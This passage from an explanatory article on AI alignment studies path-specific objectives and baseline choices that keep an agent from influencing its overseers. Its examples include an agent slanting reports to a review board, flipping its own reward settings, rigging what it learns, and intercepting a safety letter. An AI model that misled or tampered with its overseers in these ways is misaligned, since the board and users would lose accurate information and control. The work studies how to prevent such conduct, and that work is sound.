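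The researchers then gave the agent a 10% chance of a random action at each step, so it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. At the next step it observes this, treats it as the new starting point and deliberately takes the short way. These occasional rewards of 10 raise its average reward to 1.43. With a penalty of 11 for each push, the average is 0.9, still higher than for an agent that made the same mistakes but never took the short way.

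The agent responds to the person's position without trying to steer it. In *Agent Incentives*, an agent has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy would sometimes choose differently when that variable changed. A response incentive needs a path from the variable to the decision, whereas a control incentive needs a path from the decision through the variable to utility. A designer can therefore remove the control incentive and keep the response incentive, which is often what safety requires. For example, an AI system should respond when somebody presses its shutdown button but should not try to influence whether anyone presses it.

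The plant agent behaves in the same way. If the board relaxes the limit for its own reasons, the agent sees the new limit in the morning and produces 100 units. It would do the same if a typing error in its report had misled the board into relaxing the limit. Correcting the error would take time without raising the agent's score, because the score excludes any effect the correction has on the board's opinion.

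Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, trained agents with path-specific objectives in two other small games. In one, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. The player defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this choice, but not the player's strength, decides whether to attack. The player earns 2 if the opponent does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent attacks only players who retreat, so a weak player earns 2 by bluffing (defending) and 1 by retreating. An agent trained in the ordinary way learns to bluff. The path-specific objective removes the arrow from the player's choice to the opponent's decision. A weak player then earns 1 more by retreating than by defending, whatever the opponent does, and the trained agent retreats when weak.

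In the other game, the player knows a number and sends a signal to an opponent, who bets on what the number is. The player earns something only through the bet, usually when the bet is right. Removing the opponent's response makes every signal equally good, so the agent learned nothing, not even to signal honestly. Sahbane and colleagues got honest signals in both games from a shield, a monitor that rejects any policy that meets their definition of deception. But the shield needs a safe policy to start from, and theirs checked every situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

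### No incentive to influence is different from no influence

Suppose a reporting template at the plant selects reassuring readings automatically, so the slanted report is now quicker to prepare than the plain one, and today's output with the slanted report is 62 units instead of 55. The path-specific score for slanting becomes 62 + 64 = 126, which is higher than the 124 for the plain report. The agent therefore slants its report, and the board relaxes the limit with probability 0.8, just as it would for an agent that set out to mislead it.

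The agent would send the same report if a court had already fixed the limit, so it is not slanting the report to change the board's mind. Farquhar and colleagues similarly describe their agent as not intending to affect the delicate state. This only partly reassures the board, because its opinion is just as wrong.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition that would count this case as an incentive. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how people's preferences, beliefs or emotions develop, compared with an AI system that does nothing. The system need not gain from the change. This definition identifies what will happen to people if training succeeds, whereas the narrower one identifies what the agent has a reason to pursue.

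A designer who wants no influence at all could make that a constraint. Carroll and colleagues study an objective that allows only policies under which people develop exactly as they would without the system. This would forbid the quick slanted report, but also a useful repair if news of it made the board more confident. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this constraint is to do nothing.

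One of those examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows the difference. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life once he had it. An AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it. Under the no-influence constraint, the assistant does not encourage him. Carroll and colleagues also consider an objective that judges outcomes by the preferences Derek would have had without the assistant, and they group the proposal of Farquhar and colleagues with it. Under this objective, the assistant encourages him, because without its influence he would still want to be a poet. The assistant therefore causes his preferences to change, even though the objective doesn't reward that change.

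Keeping people as they are is a different goal again, and it can make an agent interfere with them. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from an agent's reward that grows as the world departs from some reference state. In one of their simulated worlds, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. But if the reference is the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because an eaten meal can't be restored.

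At the plant, an agent with a penalty for changes in the board's opinion might intercept a worrying letter from a safety inspector. The path-specific agent has no reason to do so, because the letter's effect on the board's opinion does not depend on the action the agent is scoring. Under the graphical test for incentives, the penalty gives the first agent a reason to control the board's opinion, if only to keep it from changing, because it creates a path from the agent's decision through that opinion to its utility.

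*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) deals with interference by comparing the agent's effects with those of a baseline policy that represents what happens by default, so outcomes that would have occurred anyway don't count as side effects. The path-specific objective also uses a baseline, but only to fill in the delicate state. It does not penalise the agent when the real state differs from the baseline.

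### Who decides what is delicate

The mathematics does not determine which variables belong in the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues call this choice a complicated ethical decision. In their simulation of a recommendation system, they treat users' preferences as delicate but users' loyalty as robust, assuming that a system may win loyalty through good service but should not try to change people's tastes. Someone who worries about compulsive use might well treat loyalty as delicate too.

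The mathematical structure of a problem can't settle the matter either. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI system that can show Bob conspiracy theories until he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants to see more of them. They then apply the same structure to an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired person, who feels energised afterwards. Many people would object to the first system but welcome the second. A designer who makes the person's state of mind delicate removes the incentive to influence it in both cases.

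At the plant, the hardest decision is whether to treat the operators' beliefs as delicate or robust. When the agent asks them to close a valve, the request works by changing what they believe and intend. If every human belief were delicate, the agent would gain nothing by asking. If the operators' beliefs are robust, the agent can gain by asking, but also by exaggerating the danger so that they hurry. The designer has to decide whose beliefs the agent may benefit from changing, and accept that it may then have a reason to mislead those people.

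The agent could gain if someone removed a variable from the list of delicate variables, so the list should also include the opinions of the people who maintain it.

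## Which unaffected human state to assume

A path-specific agent gains nothing by influencing its overseers, whatever baseline the designers choose, provided the simulated overseers do not depend on the action the agent is considering. The plant's designers could score the agent against a board that never changes its mind or one that flips a coin every night. Either way, a slanted report would lose the agent 5 units and gain it nothing. The choice of baseline still affects how the agent behaves, because many ordinary decisions depend on what the overseers will do next.

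### One upgrade and five boards

Suppose the agent can order an upgrade that reduces today's output by 10 units. The upgrade adds 30 units tomorrow, but only if the board has relaxed the limit to 100. If the simulated board relaxes the limit with probability p, the upgrade adds 30p − 10 to the agent's score, so the agent orders it whenever p exceeds one third.

| Simulated board | Probability of a relaxed limit | Worth of the upgrade |
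|---|---|---|
| Frozen in its present state | 0 | −10 |
| As it would be after a plain report | 0.1 | −7 |
| Already drifting towards a higher limit by itself | 0.5 | +5 |
| As it would be after a slanted report | 0.8 | +14 |
| Ideal, and aware that 100 units is safe | 1 | +20 |

The designers could carelessly make the slanted report the baseline, for example by taking the usual report as the default when the agent had been slanting its reports for months. The agent would then have no incentive to slant the next report, but it would plan as if the board had read a slanted one.

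A wrong baseline reduces real output. If the real board relaxes the limit with probability 0.1, the upgrade that scores +20 when the board is assumed to be ideal loses 7 units on average.

### Overseers frozen as they are now

The simplest baseline keeps the delicate state at its present value, z, throughout the plan. The score is then U(a, z), so the designers need to observe the overseers only once and do not need a model of how they change.

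But overseers change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence from psychology and economics that values differ between generations, that priorities shift with age, and that hunger or scarcity alters what people choose. Even making a choice can change how a person later rates the options. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds that two common practices also hold values fixed: developers aim permanently at one set of values, and personal assistants aim at the preferences they currently infer from their user.

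How much this matters depends on how often the designers take a new snapshot. If they take only one, at launch, and a small fire has made the board nervous that week, the score will reflect that nervousness for years. If they take a new one before each decision, the agent can follow the board's changes, much as a current-reward-function agent plans with whichever reward function it has at the moment. But the agent still can't prepare for a change. If the board announced on Thursday that it would relax the limit on Friday, the agent would still value Thursday's upgrade at −10.

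### Overseers who follow a forecast

Designers can replace the snapshot with a forecasting rule, F, that produces the next delicate state from the present one:

Zₜ₊₁ ~ F(Zₜ).

The rule may account for elections and scheduled reviews, but not for the agent's actions. The agent's score for an action is then the average of U(a, Z) over the forecasts, which is how the upgrade could be worth +5.

The designers need records of how overseers change when no agent is influencing them, and these records become scarce once agents are widely used. If the engineers fitted F to data from boards that had been reading slanted reports, F would predict a relaxed limit with probability 0.8, and the engineers would mistake the effects of past manipulation for natural drift.

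A forecast that is right on average can also mislead the agent. Suppose demand for the plant's product is high on half of all days, the board relaxes the limit on exactly those days, and the upgrade pays back its 30 units only when demand is high and the limit is relaxed. The upgrade is worth 0.5 × 30 − 10 = +5. Under a forecast that has the limit relaxed half the time regardless of demand, the agent calculates 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 − 10 = −2.5 and turns down a good investment. To prevent this error, the forecast has to depend on the same causes, such as demand, as the rest of the simulation.

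### Overseers as they would be under a safe policy

A counterfactual baseline keeps those shared causes. The designers choose a reference policy, π₀, and simulate how the overseers would develop if the agent followed it, with the same weather, demand and random inputs as in the real world. The score is U(a, Z(π₀)).

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to an agent's reward function, the program that turns the state of the world into a score. In their example an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid, and at each step it receives

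θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each θ is a setting of +1 or −1. The user wants only diamonds, but the program starts with the wrong settings and rewards rocks. If the agent steps onto the user's square, the user corrects both settings. If it steps onto a square where a setting is stored, that setting flips.

An agent that maximises the reward it receives will flip its settings until both are +1 and then collect everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives a reward of 2 per step, although the user's settings would give it 1 − 1 = 0.

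To prevent this, the designers pick a safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent predicts how the settings would have developed under that policy and scores its actual behavior with the predicted settings. Its objective is the sum of R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ), where Sₜ is the real state and Θ̃ₜ the counterfactual reward function. The user would have corrected the program under the safe policy, so the agent collects diamonds and gains nothing by flipping a stored setting.

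A safe policy need not be inactive. If the reference policy stood still, the agent would never reach the user, the program would keep rewarding rocks, and the counterfactual agent would collect rocks. Likewise, an inactive agent at the plant would send no report, and the board may well respond by cutting the plant's limit. Sending the plain report is a better baseline because the agent then does its job of informing the board.

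The reference policy can even be one that nobody would want the agent to follow. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot at a concert venue that hands wristbands to adults at the door and later serves drinks. It earns 1 for each drink served to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink served to someone without one. It also loses 1 each time it checks a customer's identity card. A human checks one customer in a hundred at random, and the robot loses 1 if the check exposes a mistake. The robot's best plan is to give everybody a wristband.

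Armstrong and O'Rourke make the drinks reward depend on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's card, rather than on whether the customer actually has one. Checking everyone is a poor plan, with an expected reward of −1, but it works as a baseline because it makes the counterfactual wristband depend on the customer's age. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to customers it believes to be adults. Designers should therefore judge a baseline by the human state it produces rather than by how well the policy behind it would perform.

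### Corrections that the baseline leaves out

A counterfactual that starts at launch can make an agent ignore its real overseers. Everitt and colleagues point out that their agent may disregard a real correction to its reward function if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider their counterfactual unsuitable when people want actual control over the agent.

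Suppose that in its second month the plant agent finds a cracked tank during its own inspection, and the board cuts the limit from 60 units to 40. If the reference policy includes no such inspection, the simulated board never learns of the crack and still allows 60. The agent would then plan for 60 units even though the real board allows only 40.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by restarting the baseline from the real state before every decision, so the cut to 40 becomes part of the starting point. But the restart also carries over the agent's past influence. If a slanted report misleads the board on Monday, the misled board is treated as unaffected on Tuesday. For overseers the restart is still usually the better choice, because an agent that ignores a real cut to its limit has escaped oversight altogether.

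Armstrong and O'Rourke offer another way to keep people in control, called a causal counterfactual. It bases the reward on events that the agent can't influence, used as proxies for the event people care about. The robot's drinks would affect its reward only when a human happened to check the customer's card, with +1 if the card was valid and −1 if it wasn't. This needs no imagined policy, but people have to keep making independent checks.

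The guarantee that Everitt and colleagues prove assumes that the reward function doesn't itself affect the world, that it reveals nothing about how the world works, and that the reward at each step depends only on the state at that step. Even then, the agent may want to make its real reward function more informative about the counterfactual one, perhaps by forcefully interrogating the user. A review board breaks the first assumption, because its opinion sets the limit and the limit changes what the plant produces. The path-specific objective handles this by using the simulated opinion throughout the calculation, including when setting the limit.

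### Learning that the agent cannot steer

The restart makes the agent learn from its overseers as it goes along, so it matters whether the agent can steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two conditions for an agent that is learning which reward function it should pursue.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it expects to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function is a fact about the environment, μ, which the agent can discover but not alter:

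P(R | history) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | history).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

In their example, a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent. The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1.

| What the child believes | If it asks the mother | If it asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
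| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Banker, 10 | Doctor, 1 | Riggable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Either, average 5.5 | Either, average 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Either, average 5.5 | Either, average 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |

In the first row, the child picks its own career by picking a parent. If asking the mother cost 1 under both reward functions, the child would still ask her, since 9 is more than 1, even though asking her would then be worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. In the second row, the child can't change the average, but its choice of parent still decides the answer when the parents disagree. In the third row, the choice of parent makes no difference because both parents reveal the same fact.

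Unriggable learning can go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays white or black on the toss of a coin and is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if its own side loses. It does this because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The process is still unriggable, because each colour has an even chance of being the one whose win is rewarded.

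Any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the agent pursues what it would have learned under a fixed policy. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the message itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging the message.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a grid where each step reduced the score by 0.1 and the fixed policy was to walk to the mother. When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary agent did not ask. It stayed undecided between the careers and took the banker's money, scoring 4.9 by its own measure and −0.1 by the mother's answer. The counterfactual agent went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When all four pairs of answers were equally likely, the ordinary agent asked the father, who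 was nearer, and averaged 2.45 by the mother's answer, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent.

In these results, the mother's answer counts as correct because the fixed policy consults her. The results show that the agent follows the baseline its designers chose, but not whether the mother was the right parent to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. A restarted path-specific baseline still has this problem, because the plant agent's report today affects which board it will obey tomorrow.

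### An idealised overseer

Designers could ask what the overseers would think if they were wiser, instead of what they would think without the agent. The score is then U(a, z*), where z* is the delicate state of an ideal board. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier versions of this idea, including the philosopher Roderick Firth's 1952 ideal observer, who knows and perceives everything, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

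An ideal baseline is the only one of the four that could correct the overseers' mistakes, but it is also the hardest to specify. The ideal plant board relaxes the limit if running at 100 units is safe and keeps it if not, so the upgrade is worth +20 or −10. The real board, however, is still trying to find out whether 100 units is safe. No real person can reach the ideal state, so nobody can observe how an ideal board would answer. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that each person has a single true set of preferences to recover, and cite results showing that behaviour alone does not in general separate people's biases from what they want.

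An agent could treat the ideal as an unknown fact and gather evidence about it, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning. The designers must specify how likely people are to say or do each thing, given what they truly want. The agent can't check these probabilities against data, because nobody observes what people truly want. The probabilities are also likely to be wrong for data that an agent has tampered with. If they are wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction from a real board as uninformative.

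### When preferences change, whose count?

The baselines so far leave open a moral question, which is clearest when an AI system serves the people it influences. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model for it, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, with a set of world states, a set of actions and a set Θ of cognitive states. Cognitive states cover anything that affects how a person rates an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. A transition function determines how the world and the person change after each action, and each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The same event can therefore have different rewards depending on which cognitive state is used to evaluate it.

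In one example, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In his natural state, Bob rates each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 and each step without them at 10. Once converted, he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, constant exposure earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. Over two steps, it earns 0, compared with 20. The system therefore converts Bob if it plans three or more steps ahead.

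No policy is best according to both versions of Bob. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which version's judgment to use. They compare eight ways of deciding. In the table, r(θ) is the reward for a step as judged by the person in cognitive state θ. The person's state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t, and θₙ at the end. Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it.

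| Objective | What the system maximises | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Sum of r(θₜ) | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Sum of r(θₙ) | Converts him | Encourages him | Earlier selves have no say |
| Initial reward | Sum of r(θ₀) | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Lock-in |
| Natural-shifts reward | Sum of r(θ), averaged over the θ expected if the system does nothing | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Gives up on improving people, and can still change them |
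| Constrained real-time reward | Sum of r(θₜ), using only policies that leave the person's development unchanged | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | r(θₜ) for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Plans poorly, and can still influence |
| Privileged reward | Sum of r(θ*) for one chosen θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Someone must choose θ* |
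| ParetoUD | A policy that no θ rates below inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without loss to another | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Using the initial reward amounts to assuming that the overseers stay as they were at launch, which causes lock-in. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded his preferences, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he later stopped believing them, it would convert him again. Asking Bob for his preferences every month may not help, because once the system has converted him, he will ask to remain a conspiracy theorist.

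Carroll and colleagues also describe lock-in in a cooking game, where a person who likes delivering plates comes to enjoy delivering onions after trying it. A robot that scores outcomes by the person's initial tastes has a reason to block their way to the onions, because a person who enjoys onions will deliver fewer plates. Blocking them helps the robot only because it still predicts the person's behavior from their real tastes. A path-specific objective that froze those tastes would remove this benefit too.

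The natural-shifts reward replaces the initial preferences with those the person would have had without the system's influence, so Bob can recover. This is still not enough in Derek's case. The system scores every step of his life as a poet using the ambition he would have kept without its influence, while the real Derek rates each step at −10. Similarly, a user who never saw clickbait would never become disillusioned with it, so the system scores each misleading headline as if the user still trusted it.

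Carroll and colleagues group the path-specific objective with the natural-shifts reward, but in Derek's case the two agree only if the designers leave his motivation out of the delicate state. The assistant's encouragement works by motivating him. If motivation is delicate, the career that follows doesn't count toward the assistant's score, so the assistant has no reason to encourage him. The clickbait problem remains under either objective because the loss of trust occurs along the excluded path.

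Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be practical. They use very small examples, which are enough to prove that each objective can fail but not to estimate how often it would fail with real people. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

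### Rule-setters instead of users

That conclusion concerns people whose satisfaction is the system's goal. The plant's goal is units of output, and a unit has the same value whatever the board thinks of it. In the formal model, the reward function is therefore the same for every cognitive state of the board, so there is no disagreement about whose preferences count.

Six of the eight objectives nevertheless fail at the plant. Real-time, final, initial, natural-shifts and privileged reward all reduce to total output, so an agent trained on any of them slants its report to get 147 units instead of 124. ParetoUD also allows this, because no version of the board rates 147 units below 124. These objectives change who rates the outcome but still calculate it from the board's real decision. Only myopic reward, which counts only today's output, and the constraint that the board must develop normally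 lead to a plain report.

The designers could put the board's judgement into the reward. Suppose a persuaded board counts each unit above 60 as a gain of 1 and an unpersuaded board counts it as a loss of 1. After a plain report the board is persuaded with probability 0.1, so the 40 extra units are worth 0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 40 = −32 under the natural-shifts reward. The plain report then scores 60 + 60 − 0.1 × 32 = 116.8 and the slanted one 55 + 60 − 0.8 × 32 = 89.4. This works, but the designers have to specify how the board values output. The path-specific objective leads to the same choice using only what the board would have decided.

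Caution also interferes less with an agent's purpose when the people it might influence are rule-setters. A tutor or a therapy chatbot exists to change people, so forbidding influence defeats its purpose, whereas the plant agent's job is to run a plant. If the baseline is the plain report rather than silence, the agent can send the report and produce 124 units even under the constrained objective. The board can still improve its opinions through inspectors, courts and its own experience.

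Institutions also have rules for deciding whose preferences count, which individuals often lack. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Nothing settles whether the earlier or later Alice has authority. If a board resolves that nobody may raise a limit without a two-thirds vote, its procedure determines which later decisions count.

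The dilemma remains, and lock-in is worse when it happens to overseers, because a frozen board governs everyone who lives near the plant. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model from one person to the combined preferences of a group, but a board also changes when new members replace old ones, so a model of the present members' minds would not account for changes made by the next election. A proper vote is no protection if the members base their votes on a slanted report. With rule-setters, the hard choice is more about which influences on the board are legitimate than about whose wishes to satisfy.

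### Legitimate changes of mind

Ammann's workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* starts from the claim that human values are malleable and that only some changes in them are legitimate. Because AI systems increasingly affect how people's values change, Ammann argues that they must neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An unrestricted agent can easily violate the first requirement, and assuming frozen overseers puts the second at risk.

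One natural way to draw the line is by how a person's view changed, regardless of whether the new view is correct. A board member who grows more cautious after reading accident reports for a month chose that process and could have stopped it. The case is different if the agent schedules every meeting late in the evening because tired members object less, even if the board ends up with a sensible limit.

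Researchers have recently tried to turn such intuitions into criteria. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow a change in someone's moral preferences if the change reflects a well-formed view, but perhaps not if the person had stopped deliberating over the information. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the mechanism behind the change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, counts a change as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the model's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels it represents their own values.

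Such criteria suit the study of conversations better than the training of an agent, because a board that has been skilfully misled will also feel that its new opinion is its own. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) relies less on how people feel. It proposes representing the values of individuals and institutions in a structured form that others can inspect and contest, though it concedes that much research remains before AI systems can do this reliably. The plant's board might record its reasons for each limit, so that an outsider can see which fact changed its mind and check whether that fact was true.

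Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people and propose to limit how much. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy, and cap both the gap at any single step and the total over time. They also require that, at the end, the person endorse what happened.

The endorsement test has the same weakness as the final reward, since a misled board may well approve of having been misled. The caps are more useful, but what they forbid depends on the baseline. At the plant, a slanted report raises the chance of a relaxed limit by 0.7 compared with a plain one, so a cap of 0.2 per step would rule it out. But suppose the agent discovers the cracked tank, and reporting it honestly would lower the chance of a relaxed limit from 0.5 to 0.1. If the baseline is silence, the honest report changes that chance by 0.4 and exceeds the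 cap. It has no effect relative to a policy of reporting every defect, because the baseline agent would have reported the crack too.

Kanwal and Tran likewise allow the baseline to vary with the setting. They suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, and they warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

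The same approach suits a path-specific objective for overseers. The designers can write the legitimate influences into the reference policy by having it report every defect, answer the board's questions, and present the readings in an agreed format. The simulated board then learns about the crack and grows cautious, as an informed board should, while the agent still gains nothing by slanting its reports. The people who write the reporting rules have to decide what an honest report contains, but they don't have to decide what the board should conclude from it.

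## Estimating a human response that never occurs

After choosing a baseline, the designers still have to calculate the score. They need the outcome that would follow if the agent took an action a but the overseers responded as they would have responded to the default action ā. On any given day the agent either takes a or doesn't, so no record contains this combination.

The missing average can be calculated from other data only if those data identify it, meaning that every causal model that has the assumed graph and fits the data gives the average the same value. If two such models give different values, more data of the same kind won't show which is correct.

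### Which effects experiments can reveal

In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out which path-specific effects a researcher could learn by running every possible experiment. Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause headaches, which patients treat with painkillers, and pneumonia, which they treat with antibiotics. Everything in the example except the headaches affects survival directly.

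Experiments can reveal how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it. Headaches affect survival only by leading patients to take painkillers, so the calculation can use the headaches patients would have had without AZT.

Now suppose the researchers want to hold antibiotics, rather than painkillers, at the level without AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and by determining the antibiotics a patient receives. The researchers need the pneumonia a patient would have with AZT for the direct path, and the pneumonia the same patient would have without AZT for the path through antibiotics. They would have to know how often each combination of these two outcomes occurs, but they can observe each patient only with AZT or without it.

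Pneumonia is a recanting witness here, because it has to tell one story along one path and a different story along another. In general, a variable W is a recanting witness if:

- a counted path leads from the action to W,
- a counted path leads from W to the outcome, and
- an excluded path also leads from W to the outcome.

Avin and colleagues prove that experiments cannot identify the effect if there is such a witness. If there is none, experiments can identify it, provided that each random input affects only one variable. (One sentence in Farquhar and colleagues has this rule the wrong way round, although the witness they give as an example is correct.)

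They also show that every effect that experiments can identify is equivalent to one in which all the removed arrows start at the action. The clerk who swaps the plant's report before it reaches the board removes such an arrow. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls such a point of control a counterfactual mediator, an interface through which an experimenter can control what information about the action reaches one mechanism.

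### Why two steps are enough to cause trouble

The path-specific objective also removes the arrows from each robust state to the next delicate state, and those arrows don't start at the action. Consider a two-step plan at the plant, in which the board watches how the machines run:

- action → state of the machines → tomorrow's output (counted)
- action → state of the machines → board's limit → tomorrow's output (excluded)

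The state of the machines after the first action is a recanting witness. Any longer plan also has a recanting witness if the state of the world after the first action affects both the agent's utility and its overseers.

Suppose the agent can start the machines by the usual procedure or by a new one that adds 15 units to today's output. Under either procedure, the machines run smoothly on half of all days, and they run the same way tomorrow as today. The board relaxes the limit only if it sees them running smoothly. Tomorrow the plant produces 100 units if the machines run smoothly and the board has relaxed the limit, and 60 units otherwise.

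The baseline is the usual procedure. The agent's score for the new procedure therefore combines how the machines would run under the new procedure with how the board would respond if it had seen them run under the usual one. For tomorrow, this score is 60 + 40 × the probability that the machines would run smoothly under both procedures, while the usual procedure scores 80.

| Days on which the machines run smoothly | Probability of smooth running under both | Tomorrow's output in the score | Worth of the new procedure |
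|---|---|---|---|
| The same days under both procedures | 0.5 | 80 | +15 |
| Unrelated days | 0.25 | 70 | +5 |
| Opposite days | 0 | 60 | −5 |

The engineers could test each procedure for years and get the same results in all three cases. The last case is plausible, since the new procedure might suit humid days and the usual one might suit dry days.

Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, give a general formula that shows what is missing. Adapted to the plant, the average outcome is

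Σ E[U | a, s, z] · P(z | ā, s′) · P(S(a) = s, S(ā) = s′),

summed over s, s′ and z. Here s is the machines' state that affects output, s′ is the state the board sees, and z is the board's response. Under the model's assumptions, experiments can supply the first two factors. The third is the joint distribution of the same machines' state under two different actions, and no experiment can supply that.

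The clerk can't help either. The clerk could show the board false readings, but would need to know how the machines would have run that day under the usual procedure.

### Simulators and assumptions

In a simulator, the designers can run the same day twice with the same random inputs and observe both resulting states. This works for small simulated worlds, where the designers wrote the functions themselves, and it may work for well-understood machinery.

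The designers of a simulated board, by contrast, would have to fit it to records of real boards. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) separates the part of a causal model that experiments can usually test from the part that describes how one individual's outcomes under different actions are related. Data cannot determine the second part, so the analyst has to choose it. Two simulators could match every record of the board and still give different answers about what this board would have done yesterday. The choice may even depend on how a programmer happened to use the random numbers.

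Sometimes background knowledge can justify the choice. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives monotonicity as an assumption that can make the joint distribution identifiable. At the plant, monotonicity would mean that the new procedure never spoils a day that would otherwise have gone smoothly. Both procedures succeed on half of all days, so they would have to succeed on the same days, and the new one would be worth +15. An engineer might be able to defend this assumption for machines, but it is harder to defend for people, since a reassuring report may calm one board member and make another suspicious.

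Even without a recanting witness, the designers need the cross-world condition behind Pearl's formula. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that a structural causal model with independent random inputs builds this condition in, which makes it easy to overlook. Unlike most medical researchers, designers of an AI system can randomise the agent's actions, but this doesn't remove hidden causes shared by the overseers' response and the outcome. For example, a heatwave could slow the machines and also make the board irritable. The designers can adjust for the weather if they record it, but they are unlikely to record everything that affects a board's mood.

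If no assumption seems safe, the designers can use bounds instead. In the example, the data alone show that the new procedure is worth between −5 and +15, so a cautious agent would keep the usual one. If the new procedure added 25 units today, it would be worth at least +5, and the agent could adopt it without knowing which days were which.

The difficulty also disappears if the machines and the limit don't interact. If smooth running and a relaxed limit each added a fixed number of units, the average score would depend only on how often each occurred. Avin and colleagues note that linear models can avoid the problem this way.

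### Recanting twins

Statisticians have recently tried replacing the quantity they can't estimate with a similar one they can. Iván Díaz proposed one such method, the recanting twin, in 2023. When the calculation needs two values of the witness from the same individual, the method keeps one and draws the other at random from its distribution under the relevant action. At the plant, the designers would score both procedures using the board's response to a randomly chosen day under the usual procedure. Both would therefore score 60 + 40 × 0.25 = 70 for tomorrow, and the new one would be worth +15, the units it adds today, whatever the truth was.

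Farquhar and colleagues do something similar in practice. Their formal definition uses the same random inputs for both actions, but they recommend estimating the overseers' later state by taking a new sample from its distribution under a trusted policy. They accept that such estimates will sometimes be inaccurate, but point out that the agent still has no incentive to control the delicate state. The inaccuracy affects the quality of the agent's other decisions.

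Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, examined how large the inaccuracy can be. The twin effect along a path is zero if no one is affected through that path. In a linear outcome model, it equals the original effect if the witness and the later mediator don't interact. It has the same sign as the original effect if the path affects everyone in the same direction.

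Outside these conditions, the two methods often disagree. Le and colleagues simulated four kinds of system with a continuous mediator, each under 320 combinations of parameters. They found that the methods ranked the paths differently in 37.5% to 59.7% of the combinations. For the two paths where the effects can differ, the sign was wrong in 8.1% to 36.7%, depending on the path and the system. In the system with a binary witness and a binary outcome, most of the wrong signs involved differences below 0.05.

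The parameter values did not come from any real application, so the percentages don't predict how often an agent would choose badly. But a wrong sign matters to an agent because it makes a harmful action look worthwhile. This would happen with the new starting procedure if the machines ran smoothly on opposite days, since the twin would give it +15 instead of −5. Le and colleagues found that ranking errors became more common as the witness's values under the two actions became more negatively correlated. No experiment can measure this correlation, but for binary outcomes they derive error bounds that analysts can calculate from data.

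### Proxy variables

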